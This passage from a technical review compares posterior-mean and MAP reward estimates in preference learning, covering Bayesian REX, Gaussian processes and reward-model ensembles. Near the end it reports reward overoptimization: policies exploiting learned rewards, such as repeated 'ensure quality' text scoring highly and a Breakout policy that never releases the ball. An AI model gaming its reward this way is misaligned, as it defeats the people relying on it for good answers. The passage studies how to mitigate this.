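For the same reward model, α can differ by a factor of about two million depending on which parameters count. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), the open reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was trained on about 80,000 comparisons. Its last layer computes a score from 4,096 features. α is about 20 if only that layer's weights count, and about 0.00001 if all eight billion weights do.

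The number of comparisons per parameter also varies widely among other open models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* contains 40,476 human comparisons. Its developers held out 5 percent of them, dropped the ties, and trained models with 70 billion parameters and 8,192 final features. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to eight billion parameters on 26 million comparisons, most of them labelled by language models. Some models have only their last layer trained. *AdaJudge* lists one, GRM-llama3-8B-distill, with 700,000 comparisons. In one experiment in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) used at most 3,200 comparisons for 2,048 features.

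| Reward model | Comparisons | α for the last layer | α for all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Llama 3.2 1B (Yao and colleagues) | 800 to 3,200 | 0.4 to 1.6 | (last layer only) |
| Llama 3.3 70B on *HelpSteer3-Preference* | up to 38,452 | up to 4.7 | 0.0000005 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 80,000 | 20 | 0.00001 |
| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | 700,000 | 170 | (last layer only) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 26 million | 6,300 | 0.003 |

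With fixed features and a Gaussian prior, averaging over the posterior would gain almost nothing at α = 20. In the earlier example, the MAP estimate's squared error was only about 3 percent above the minimum even at α = 5. But in three of these five models, training also changed the rest of the network, so the last layer's weights are only some of the parameters trained.

### Effective dimension

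Counting weights treats all directions in feature space alike, although some features hardly vary and so hardly affect any comparison. An effective dimension counts each direction by how much the data reveal about it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the ridge effective dimension,

d_eff(λ) = Σᵢ sᵢ / (sᵢ + λ),

where sᵢ is the variance of the features along their i-th principal direction. For a Bradley–Terry fit, the relevant variances are those of the feature differences. With a Gaussian prior of variance τ², λ is roughly 1/(nhτ²), where h is the average Fisher information in one choice, about 0.2 in the earlier example with γτ² = 1. A term near 1 means that the comparisons determine the weight in that direction, and a term near 0 means that the prior does.

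The expected squared error in estimating a new reward difference is then roughly d_eff/(nh). The table applies this formula to 80,000 comparisons and 4,096 features with γτ² = 1.

| Variance along the i-th direction | Effective dimension | Comparisons per effective parameter | Unexplained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 3,300 | 25 | 20% |
| Proportional to 1/i | 2,100 | 37 | 13% |
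| Proportional to 1/i² | 150 | 530 | 1% |

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) finds that the variances of last-layer features follow a power law, so the first row is too pessimistic for real models. How far off it is depends on the exponent and on whether the feature differences between two answers to the same prompt have the same pattern as the features.

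Correlated features should narrow the gap between the posterior mean and mode further. The posterior is narrow in the directions that the comparisons measure well, so its mean and mode are close there. In the other directions it stays close to the prior, and a Gaussian prior has the same mean and mode.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains more parameters than training the last layer alone, but fewer than training the whole model. It keeps each pretrained matrix fixed and adds to it a product BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, with r small. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) counts the trained parameters as 2 × (number of adapted matrices) × (width of the model) × r. For 64 matrices of width 2,048 and r = 8, this gives 2,097,152. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) arrives at 2,093,056 dimensions for such a setup, slightly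 fewer because different pairs of B and A can have the same product. With 80,000 comparisons, α would be about 0.04.

Even this count may be far too high. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of directions in weight space to which training can be restricted and still reach a target performance. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* cites 2021 work in which Aghajanyan and colleagues found intrinsic dimensions of at most about 1,600 for the tasks they studied. If a reward model's intrinsic dimension were similar, 80,000 comparisons would give an α of about 50.

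However, intrinsic dimension measures how many directions are enough for a good fit. A learner that trains two million parameters has a posterior over all two million, and the extra ones are harmless only if they barely change the reward. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, says there is still no formal theory of how the best rank, the intrinsic dimension and the dataset size are related.

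### Pretrained weights as a prior

When a developer trains only the last layer, pretraining supplies the features but not a prior for the weights. The features still make even a plain Gaussian prior on the weights informative about rewards. If each weight has variance τ², the rewards of answers A and B have prior covariance τ² φ(A)·φ(B), where φ denotes the features. Under this prior, answers with similar features therefore tend to have similar rewards. This is often sensible, but it can fail when a small change matters a lot, such as one wrong digit in a calculation. RM-Bench, a benchmark used for the *HelpSteer3-Preference* models, tests such cases with rejected answers that can differ from the correct one by a single word.

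When a developer trains the whole network, early stopping or a penalty acts roughly like a Gaussian prior centred on the pretrained weights. *HelpSteer3-Preference* tried three learning rates and evaluated checkpoints at regular intervals, and so tuned the width of this prior by performance. The new last layer has no pretrained values, so its prior is centred on an arbitrary starting point.

Such a prior is convenient, and its width is tuned. Pretraining gives no reason to think that the weights of people's true reward vary around the pretrained weights equally in every direction. However, a narrow prior has the useful side effect of nearly ruling out the copies with swapped hidden units that made averaging the weights fail in the earlier example.

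### Sparse preferences

People may care about only a few of the features that a network computes. Yao and colleagues assume that at most k of the d true weights differ from zero. They measure the squared error in reward differences, averaged over the training pairs. Without sparsity, the lowest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to d/n. With sparsity, they prove that it falls to

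(k/n) log(d/k).

Maximum likelihood restricted to k nonzero weights reaches this rate, but finding that fit generally requires searching every set of k features. A fit with an absolute-value penalty is much easier to compute and does not require knowing k. Its error is at most proportional to (k/n) log d if the features meet a restricted eigenvalue condition, which rules out small groups of features that nearly duplicate others. The correlated features of a language model may well violate this condition, in which case the guarantee weakens to √((k/n) log d).

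For d = 2,048 and k = 150, the 2,048 becomes about 390 in the optimal rate and about 1,140 in the rate for the penalised fit. Both figures leave out large constants. If true rewards differ by at most 1, the theorem's bound on the penalised fit's squared error with 3,200 comparisons exceeds 2,000, although that error can't exceed 4. The theorem shows how the error scales but gives almost no information about its size in a dataset like this.

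In experiments, Yao and colleagues froze the Llama model and trained its last layer on subsets of 76,300 human comparisons. Penalising that layer improved test accuracy by at least 3 percent. When they trained the whole network and penalised only the last layer, the best penalty improved accuracy by 0.9 percent.

The baseline in these tests had no penalty. With α below 2, an unpenalised fit would be expected to diverge even if people chose at random, so the baseline depended on when training stopped. A squared penalty might have given much of the same gain. The penalised fit used about 4.5 percent of the features with 800 comparisons and 7.5 percent with 3,200. The number of features it selects also depends on the sample size and the penalty, so it does not directly measure how many features people care about.

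Yao and colleagues add 0.5/√n times the sum of the absolute weights to the average loss over n comparisons. This penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior with scale b = 2/√n, so the prior narrows as comparisons accumulate, as in *RewardUQ*. The scale is 0.07 for 800 comparisons and half that for 3,200. This prior is therefore also a matter of convenience, although the belief behind it, that the weights are sparse, is reasonable. Whether that belief is true also depends on the coordinates, because rotating the features leaves the set of possible linear rewards unchanged but can turn a sparse weight vector into one with no zeros.

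A prior that expresses sparsity more literally would give each weight some probability of being exactly zero. The posterior density would then be infinite at zero, so the MAP estimate of every weight would be zero whatever choices people made in the comparisons. The posterior mean would still be a sensible estimate. The penalised fit used in practice for sparse rewards is instead the mode under a Laplace prior.

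### Rewards learned from other people

A learner can estimate a prior from data when it has already fitted rewards for other people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on one user's choices alone needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance, more than most users would make. If everyone's reward were a mixture of ten shared rewards, a new user would have only ten parameters to estimate, and 20 comparisons would give α = 2.

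*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) uses a similar structure to connect characteristics of the user, such as age or education, with features of the answer. With 20 characteristics and 4,096 features, the full matrix of weights has 81,920 entries. A matrix of the same size with rank 3 has 3 × (20 + 4,096 − 3) = 12,339 free parameters. The method fits the matrix by maximum likelihood with a limit on its rank.

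Of the possible priors, a prior over users' weights is the easiest to justify as a real distribution, because a new user is plausibly a draw from the same population as earlier ones. It is also the most likely to have several peaks. Suppose half of all users have a weight of +2 on detail and the other half have a weight of −2, and a new user prefers the more detailed of two answers that differ by 1 in this feature. The probability that this user belongs to the first group is now 0.88, so the posterior mean of the weight is 1.52 and the mode is 2. The mode's expected squared error is 1.91, about 14 percent more than the mean's 1.68. This gap is larger than in the examples with a Gaussian prior, and it occurs after one comparison per person, which is where personalised reward models have to start.

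### Gaussian features, independent labels and linear rewards

The exact theory assumes Gaussian features, but many of its results also hold for non-Gaussian features, a property called universality. The likelihood depends on the features only through w·x, a sum over many features. If no small group of features dominates the sum, it is nearly Gaussian, so only the means and covariances of the features matter. This is why the predictions for logistic regression also held for genetic features with three possible values.

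Universality can fail when one feature matters a lot. Suppose a flag for whether an answer refuses the request has a weight of 5 and differs between the two answers in 10 percent of pairs. In those pairs people choose the favoured answer 99.3 percent of the time, so the choices reveal the sign of the weight but little about its size. If nothing else affected the choices, a Gaussian feature with the same variance would carry about 13 times as much information about this weight, because it would often produce smaller differences and closer choices. The Gaussian theory would therefore overstate how accurately the weight can be estimated. The posterior mean would also lie above the mode, as it did after a single win with a wide prior.

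Independence is doubtful for modern datasets. Liu and colleagues look for pairs that their current reward model ranks wrongly, then retrieve up to eight similar pairs for labelling. If the new labels follow the noise model, the reason for choosing these pairs does not affect the posterior, but the features no longer follow the distribution in the theory.

Selecting by label is riskier. In a later stage, Liu and colleagues keep certain pairs only if the existing label matches the choice of a reward model trained on human-verified data and of at least one other automatic judge. Suppose people prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, but the reward model and the other judges all favour B. The filter would keep only the labels for B, and more data would make the next reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

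Even so, the filtering worked well on benchmarks. In an early version of the dataset, 12 million additional uncurated comparisons did not improve on the initial model, while about 290,000 curated ones were enough to beat the best earlier open model. The raw number of labels is therefore a poor measure of n, and an α of 6,300 for such a dataset does not mean 6,300 independent human judgments per feature.

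The remaining assumption is that the reward is linear. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, drop it and bound the regret of a deep reward model fitted by maximum likelihood. Regret here is the true reward lost by choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward. Their bound holds at any sample size and uses no prior. Its main term shrinks with n as

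n^(−b / ((d + 2b)(3 − 2m))),

where d is the dimension of the input, b measures how smooth the true reward is, and m, between 0 and 1, measures how clearly people prefer the best answer.

With d = 10, b = 2 and very clear preferences (m close to 1), halving this term requires 128 times as many comparisons. With no assumption about clarity (m = 0), halving it requires about two million times as many. With d = 4,096, halving it would require more comparisons than there are atoms in the universe, even with clear preferences. Reward models evidently learn much faster than this, so real rewards must have more structure than smoothness. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves a related bound for networks that take embeddings as input, and its rate also worsens as the embedding dimension grows. Bounds of this type cover neither the posterior mean nor the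 posterior mode, so they can't be used to choose between them.

### Bayes-optimal theory for neural networks

Physicists have extended the exact calculation to networks in stages. In 2023 Hugo Cui and colleagues studied deep networks with random weights and a number of examples proportional to the input dimension. They found that ridge regression with a tuned penalty was Bayes-optimal for numerical labels. With so few examples per weight, even an ideal learner can recover only the linear part of the network. In 2024 Antoine Maillard and colleagues studied the case where the number of examples is proportional to the square of the dimension, and so comparable to the number of weights, but only for networks with one hidden layer and a quadratic activation.

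*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with several hidden layers and more general activations at this larger scale, and finds two phases. Below a critical number of examples, the lowest possible error does not depend on the detailed distribution of the hidden weights, so the shape of the prior hardly matters. Above it, individual hidden units in the learner start to match units in the target network, beginning with those that affect the output most. Deeper layers need more data for this. An optimally trained network then beats a model with fixed random features and a tuned penalty, even when that model has about three times as many parameters.

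Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, give a version of effective dimension for a network with one hidden layer. If the hidden units differ in importance, only the k_c most important ones are learnable from n examples. For importances that fall as a sufficiently steep power law, the Bayes-optimal error is proportional to

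k_c d / n,

which is the number of learnable weights divided by the number of examples. If the i-th unit's output weight is proportional to 1/i, four times as much data doubles k_c and halves the error, until every unit is learnable. The error then falls in proportion to 1/n. Networks trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, came close to the optimal error when their width was near k_c, while wider ones overfitted. Choosing the right size thus brought a point estimate most of the benefit of averaging, much as a tuned penalty does in the linear model.

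Researchers have also applied the theory to attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different words. *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (2025) derives the optimal error when the tokens are Gaussian and rotation does not change the distribution of the weight matrices. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) uses the error of the posterior mean as a lower bound on the error of trained attention models, assuming that the ideal learner knows the prior and how the data were generated.

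None of these priors resembles the one needed for a reward model. Barbier and colleagues draw the weights independently from a distribution that is given to the learner. Nguyen and Barbier draw random orthogonal directions, and their ideal learner is also given the activation function and the noise level. A fine-tuned reward model, however, starts from weights that pretraining has organised. The derivations for wide networks are mostly heuristic, although simulations support them. The main examples also use numerical labels rather than binary choices.

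Computing the posterior mean is also difficult. To check their formulas, Barbier and colleagues started their sampler close to the target network's weights, and Nguyen and Barbier started theirs with the learnable units already correct. This isn't possible in reward learning, where the correct weights are unknown. Barbier and colleagues found that, for some targets, the algorithms they tested got stuck at worse solutions when started from ordinary points. They argue that escaping would often take time exponential in the input dimension.

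## Experiments that draw both estimates from one posterior

Sampling from the posterior over a whole network's weights is hard, but treating only the last layer as uncertain makes it much easier. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) used this simplification to learn rewards for Atari games, then trained one policy on the posterior mean and another on the MAP estimate. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with different features. Both papers call the method Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, or Bayesian REX.

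### How Bayesian REX works

For each game, the learner receives 12 recordings of mediocre play, called demonstrations, and a ranking of them by their true scores. It never sees the scores themselves. The ranking gives 66 pairwise comparisons, which the learner uses as follows:

1. Train a network on the ranked demonstrations, then freeze everything except its last layer. The reward of a game state s is now w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a vector of about 64 features.
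2. Add up the features of all the states in each demonstration i to get a single vector Φᵢ. The total reward of the demonstration is w·Φᵢ.
3. Start from random weights. Propose new ones by adding a little Gaussian noise and rescaling the result to length 1.
4. Compute the posterior density of the new weights, using the Bradley–Terry probability σ(β w·(Φⱼ − Φᵢ)) for each comparison in which j beat i. If the density is higher than before, accept the proposal. Otherwise accept it with probability equal to the ratio of the two densities.
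5. Repeat the last two steps 100,000 times or more. The weights visited along the way approximate draws from the posterior.

The vectors Φᵢ never change, so each proposal needs only a few inner products, and 100,000 proposals take about five minutes on a laptop. Brown and colleagues estimate that a single draw would take more than ten hours with Ramachandran and Amir's older likelihood, which requires solving a reinforcement learning problem for every proposal.

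The next table gives the average true score over 30 games. T-REX is an earlier method that fits the whole network to the same demonstrations by maximum likelihood.

| Game | Best demonstration | Mean, 2019 | MAP, 2019 | Mean, 2020 | MAP, 2020 | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 879 | 1,843 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 393 | 420 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 450 | 570 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
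| Seaquest | 600 | 967 | 571 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,438 | 1,440 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

In 2019 the MAP reward did better on four of the five games, although its lead on Space Invaders was negligible. In 2020 the posterior mean did better on three. Seaquest is the only game where the mean did better in both years.

Even the 2020 result is uncertain, because two tables in the paper's appendix repeat the main table's scores with the mean and MAP labels swapped. If the appendix labels are right, MAP won three games and the mean two. Further evaluations in the appendix mostly support the main table. On Enduro, for example, the mean scored 497 and MAP 134. But on Beam Rider the order is reversed, with 5,737 for the mean and 5,283 for MAP. The text about Enduro also describes the MAP policy as better, which contradicts the main table.

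### Noise from reinforcement learning

Both papers describe training one policy for each reward. Scores from the 30 games measure how well that policy plays, but not how much the score would change if training were repeated. On Beam Rider and Breakout, the 2020 differences are less than one standard error, even counting only the variation between games. On Enduro and Seaquest, they are more than ten standard errors, so those policies do differ, but chance in training could be the reason.

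The Enduro gap looks especially suspicious because both rewards led to scores between 470 and 480 when Brown and colleagues used features trained on the rankings alone. The score of 135 could come from a bad MAP reward under the other features or from a failed training run. Policies trained on an ensemble of five T-REX networks also had erratic scores, slightly above both Bayesian REX policies on Space Invaders but zero on Seaquest.

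The 2019 paper contains direct evidence that training did not find the best policy for the reward it was given. Brown and Niekum scored several Breakout policies under the posterior mean reward:

| Breakout policy | Total posterior mean reward | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the posterior mean reward | 88 | 393 |
| Trained on the MAP reward | 2,030 | 420 |
| Never releases the ball | 6,256 | 0 |

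A perfect optimiser of total reward would have scored at least 6,256 in the first row. Reinforcement learning usually discounts distant rewards, which may explain part of the shortfall, since the game with no ball ran for almost 100,000 steps. But the policy trained on the mean reward played well only because training did not find the useless behaviour that scores higher under this reward. On Enduro, too, the policy trained on the MAP reward collected more of the mean reward (209) than the policy trained on the mean reward did (164). The true game score is therefore a poor measure of a reward estimate's accuracy.

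### What twelve demonstrations can determine

With 66 comparisons and 64 features, α is about 1, where a gap between the estimates would be easiest to see. But all 66 difference vectors come from 12 demonstrations, so they span at most 11 dimensions. The comparisons contain no information about the weights in the other 53 or more directions. The labels are also redundant, because the 11 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 55, yet the likelihood treats all 66 as independent.

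In nearly all of the unmeasured directions, positive and negative weights are about equally likely, so the posterior mean is close to zero. If some weights reproduce the whole ranking, the exact mode should also be small in these directions, because the weight vector has a fixed length and any weight in an unmeasured direction leaves less for the directions that explain the ranking.

However, the published algorithm produces only a list of samples. If the reported MAP estimate is the most probable sample, it still has random weights in the unmeasured directions. With a Gaussian posterior and 63 free directions, for example, the most probable of 10,000 independent draws, about as many as the 2020 paper kept, would have an expected squared error almost 1.5 times the posterior mean's. The exact mode would have the same error as the mean, because a Gaussian's mean and mode coincide.

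The fixed length of w also affects the size of the rewards, because the average of several different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1. For two vectors at right angles, the average has length 0.71. Brown and colleagues do not mention rescaling the average. Unless they did, the mean policy trained on smaller rewards than the MAP policy, and many reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to the scale of rewards.

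The 2020 paper sets β, the inverse temperature of the noise model, to 1 for all the Atari games. Two weak Beam Rider policies had predicted total rewards of 17.1 and 22.7. Under the noise model, the policy with the higher total would win 99.6 percent of comparisons. The assumed noise is therefore low for many pairs, which is appropriate for labels that come from the true score.

When labels have no noise and β is large, the mode approaches the maximum-margin solution, while the mean approaches the average of all weights that reproduce the ranking. In the earlier theory, for Gaussian features and large α, maximum margin needs about 13 percent more data than the Bayes-optimal method to reach the same accuracy. An experiment with one training run per reward could not detect an effect that small.

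Both estimates also use the same features, which maximum likelihood had already fitted to the same rankings. The 2019 paper took these features directly from T-REX networks, and Brown and Niekum suspected that they were overfitted. In 2020 the network also learned to reconstruct the screen and to predict actions, future states and the time between two states. How the features were trained affected scores far more than the choice between mean and mode. On Beam Rider, scores were below 200 with the extra tasks alone, around 4,000 with the ranking alone, and above 5,500 with both.

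### Do the results contradict the theorem?

The squared-error theorem concerns average error under a correct prior and noise model, so the Atari results do not contradict it. Bayesian REX was tested on five fixed games whose scores need not be linear in the learned features, and it was evaluated by game score after imperfect training. As with Choi and Kim's experiments, a better result for MAP shows that the posterior mean's theoretical advantage need not appear in practice.

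Another experiment in the 2020 paper comes closer to the theorem's conditions. Brown and colleagues generated 100 random grid worlds with four features and drew the true reward for each at random. The policy from the posterior mean achieved 0.421 less value than the best policy with five ranked demonstrations, and 0.019 less with ten. They did not report the MAP estimate here, although comparing the two estimates across 100 random rewards would have been much more informative than comparing them on five games.

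The spread of the posterior was sometimes more useful than either point estimate. In the 2020 Beam Rider experiment, a policy that did nothing had a higher predicted mean reward than a partly trained policy that played reasonably well, 102.5 against 57.6. The fifth percentiles gave a clear warning, at −1,557 for doing nothing and 31.5 for the other policy. This check failed on Seaquest, where even the fifth percentile for doing nothing was far above the mean for every partly trained policy. Adding one ranked demonstration of doing nothing lowered its predicted mean from 2,472 to −322. Averaging over the posterior therefore doesn't protect against a bad policy if the features and comparisons provide no evidence against it.

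### Gaussian processes

Many researchers who report a posterior mean reward are in fact using the mode. This is common with Gaussian processes, which put a prior directly on the reward function. Under this prior, the rewards of any set of options are jointly normal, and a function called the kernel gives their covariances. The linear reward with a Gaussian prior is a special case.

In 2005 Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani applied Gaussian processes to pairwise comparisons with a probit noise model. The posterior is not Gaussian, so they used the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a Gaussian that is centred on the mode and has the same curvature there. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), which is about robots that learn from people, uses the mode in place of the posterior mean. *DT-PBO* (2025), which compares Gaussian processes with decision trees, also uses the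 Laplace approximation.

*A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) derives the exact posterior, which is a skew Gaussian process. Each comparison removes most of one tail and leaves the other nearly intact, as in the earlier example of a single win under a wide prior.

A similar case shows how inaccurate the Laplace approximation can be. Suppose the reward difference between A and B has prior variance 100, the perception noise has variance 1, and A wins once.

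| | Exact posterior | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the distribution | 7.9 (mean) | 2.4 (mode) |
| Standard deviation | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Probability that B is really better | 3% | 27% |
| Probability that A wins again | 96% | 72% |

The mode correctly puts A ahead. Most of the harm comes from the Gaussian around it, which assigns a lot of probability to A being behind, even though the comparison had almost ruled that out. *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes* (Takeno et al., 2023) also finds that Gaussian approximations can give inaccurate probabilities for the outcome of a comparison.

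The prior variance of 100 is similar to the one in an example by Benavoli and colleagues. They give each reward a variance of 50, so the difference in reward between two distant options has a variance of about 100. Even with 45 comparisons among 25 options, the exact posterior was strongly skewed and the Laplace approximation was inaccurate. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020), gives an example with seven comparisons in which the Laplace approximation underestimates the mean.

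Benavoli and colleagues also compared the exact posterior with the Laplace approximation in preferential Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm searches for the best option by choosing which pairs to compare. They used six test functions with one to six inputs, a limit of 100 comparisons, and 20 repetitions. The algorithm found better options with the exact posterior on all six functions, under both rules they tried for choosing the next comparison.

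It also beat expectation propagation, another Gaussian approximation. *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) explains that expectation propagation tries to match the posterior's mean and variance instead of its mode and curvature. A roughly correct mean was therefore not enough for expectation propagation to perform as well.

These results are good evidence for using the exact posterior to choose comparisons, but weaker evidence for preferring the mean to the mode as the reward estimate. One of the rules picks the option whose advantage over the current best has the highest upper credible limit, so it depends on the spread of the posterior. In the single-comparison example, the upper end of a 95 percent interval is about 10 under the Laplace approximation and about 20 under the exact posterior. An algorithm with the wrong spread collects different data, which also makes its later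 estimates worse. Benavoli and colleagues fitted the kernel's settings separately for each method, so the methods did not use exactly the same prior.

Their classification experiments show how badly a method can choose its data. On eight datasets, each method started with ten labelled examples and chose 90 more. With the Laplace approximation, accuracy often failed to improve, and the algorithm kept selecting examples that were already labelled. The exact posterior did best on every dataset. To separate the effect of the estimate from the effect of data collection, an experimenter would have to give both methods the same fixed comparisons and test the resulting rewards on new ones.

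### Rankings from a few games

The same skewness affects rankings of players who have played few games. Suppose two players face an opponent whose strength is known to be zero, and the Bradley–Terry model holds. The first player wins the only game, while the second wins 40 of 41. With a normal prior of standard deviation 10, the estimates are:

| Record | MAP estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
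| 1 win in 1 game | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| 40 wins in 41 games | 3.7 | 4.2 |

The mode ranks the second player higher, while the posterior mean ranks the first player higher. The mean's ranking is correct if strengths vary as widely as the prior implies, because most players who beat this opponent would then be far stronger than the opponent. Such wide variation is implausible in most games. With a prior standard deviation of 1, both methods rank the second player well ahead. When data are this scarce, an overly wide prior distorts the mean more than the mode, so it is worth checking the prior's width before switching from the mode to the mean.

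## Experiments with language-model reward models

In the Atari experiments only about 64 weights were uncertain, so a laptop could sample from their posterior in minutes. Fine-tuning a language-model reward model changes millions or billions of weights, and nobody can sample from the exact posterior over that many. Researchers use substitutes, and with some of these they cannot distinguish the posterior mean from the mode.

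### Substitutes for the posterior

The most common substitute is an ensemble. A developer fine-tunes the same pretrained model several times on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and combines the resulting models' scores. The seed sets the starting values of the new last layer and the order of the training data. If the members were independent draws from the posterior, the average of five members' scores would have an expected squared error only 20 percent above the lowest possible.

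The members of a reward-model ensemble are not draws from the posterior, because they all minimise the same loss on the same data. With a linear reward and a squared penalty, they would all reach the same MAP estimate if training ran to the end, and the ensemble would have no spread. The spread of a real ensemble comes from early stopping, from the many minima of a network's loss, and from directions in weight space that the comparisons don't constrain, where weights stay near their random starting values. Averaging the members removes much of this randomness, but it can't remove errors that come from the comparisons, since all members learned from the same ones.

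Perturbing the data and the prior before each fit comes closer to posterior sampling. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) randomly drop a quarter of the newer comparisons and 40 percent of the older ones, shift the centre of the prior by a random amount, and refit. Repeated fits then differ most where data are scarce, as posterior draws would.

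The Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the mode, can also be applied to only some of a language model's weights. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the LoRA weights after ordinary training. The paper also replaces the network with its linear approximation around the MAP weights, which gives each answer's reward a normal distribution centred on its MAP reward. The posterior mean therefore equals the MAP estimate by construction, and the method adds only a standard deviation.

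Variational methods approximate the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) uses Beta distributions to represent uncertainty about the probability that people prefer one answer to another, but fits a single value for each of the network's weights.

Finally, a developer can average the weights of several fine-tuned models into one network. Yang and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues got better results this way than with ordinary ensembles, using less compute per score. Averaging weights failed in the earlier example with swapped hidden units, but models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are unlikely to differ by such swaps if their weights change only a little. If the reward is nearly linear in the weights between these models,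 the averaged network's reward is close to the average of their rewards.

| Substitute | What varies | Reward before any penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Training seed | Average over training runs |
| Laplace approximation | Weights, as a Gaussian around the mode | MAP reward |
| Beta distribution | Probability of each human choice | Reward from a single fit |
| Averaged weights | Training run | Roughly the average over training runs |

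### Averaging, caution and data collection

Papers often merge three uses of ensembles and approximate posteriors. A developer can score each answer by r̄, its average reward across the ensemble or approximate posterior, which is the posterior mean if the approximation is good. A cautious developer scores answers by r̄ − c·s, where s is the standard deviation of the reward and c > 0, or by the lowest score any member gives. Someone who collects data can use s to decide which pairs to show people next, and still fit an ordinary point estimate at the end.

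Only scoring answers by r̄ tests the posterior mean against the mode. Penalising uncertainty is a separate choice, because the RLHF objective is linear in the reward and a correct posterior mean needs no penalty. If subtracting c·s raises the average true reward, then r̄ must have been too high for uncertain answers. This is plausible for an ensemble, because a correct prior would pull the scores of poorly measured answers toward the average, while averaging several lightly regularised fits has no comparable effect. The penalty partly makes up for the missing prior, so its success is weak evidence about whether the mean or the mode of a proper posterior is better.

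### Reward overoptimization

Reward overoptimization occurs when a language model's reward keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls. In an extreme case reported by Yang and colleagues, long training produced an answer that repeated phrases such as "ensure quality". The reward model scored it 7.1, while a larger model used in place of human judgment scored it −0.9.

The optimizer's curse explains why selected answers are worse than their scores indicate, but not why quality falls as optimisation increases. If the errors are independent and normal with equal variance, selecting from more answers still raises the expected true reward, though by less than it raises the scores. Quality falls only if the highest-scoring answers are worse than those just below them. This can happen when optimisation reaches kinds of text that were absent from the comparisons and that the reward model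 badly overrates.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss from training on an imperfect reward grows exponentially with the size of the reward's errors and with 1/β, where β is the KL coefficient. The formula for the optimal policy shows why. Suppose the reference model produces a repetitive answer once in 10,000 attempts. The answer's true reward is 1 below that of all other answers, but the reward model scores it 2 too high, which puts it 1 above them. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the answer's odds by e^10, or about 22,000, and the language model then gives it 69 percent of the time.

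Suppose five reward models score the answers and only one makes this mistake. The average error is 0.4, so the answer still scores 0.6 below the others and training makes it even rarer. If all five make the mistake, the average is no better than a single model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that, as an ensemble grows, training on its average approaches the performance of training on the true reward if the members' errors are unbiased, but a shared error persists.

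They also compared training methods with the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n sampling came close to this trade-off, while three common training algorithms fell well short. Best-of-n sampling is therefore a better way to test a reward model, because the result depends less on how well the training algorithm worked.

### What plain averaging gained with simulated labels

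*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses a design that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced in 2022. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters labels pairs of answers in place of people. Much smaller reward models learn from those labels, and the gold model then scores the answers that optimisation against them produces.

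The comparisons covered 46,000 prompts, and Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels in the noisier condition. They trained five reward models of each size for five epochs. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters. They drew up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts for best-of-n sampling, and used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was then the standard algorithm for RLHF, for reinforcement learning.

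The next table shows the percentage of answers that the gold model scored higher than those from a single reward model, with a quarter of the labels flipped. 50% means no gain. The cautious score subtracts half the variance between members.

| Size of each reward model | Optimisation | Average of five | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| 44 million | Best-of-n | 57.8 | 58.2 |
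| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2 | 63.1 |

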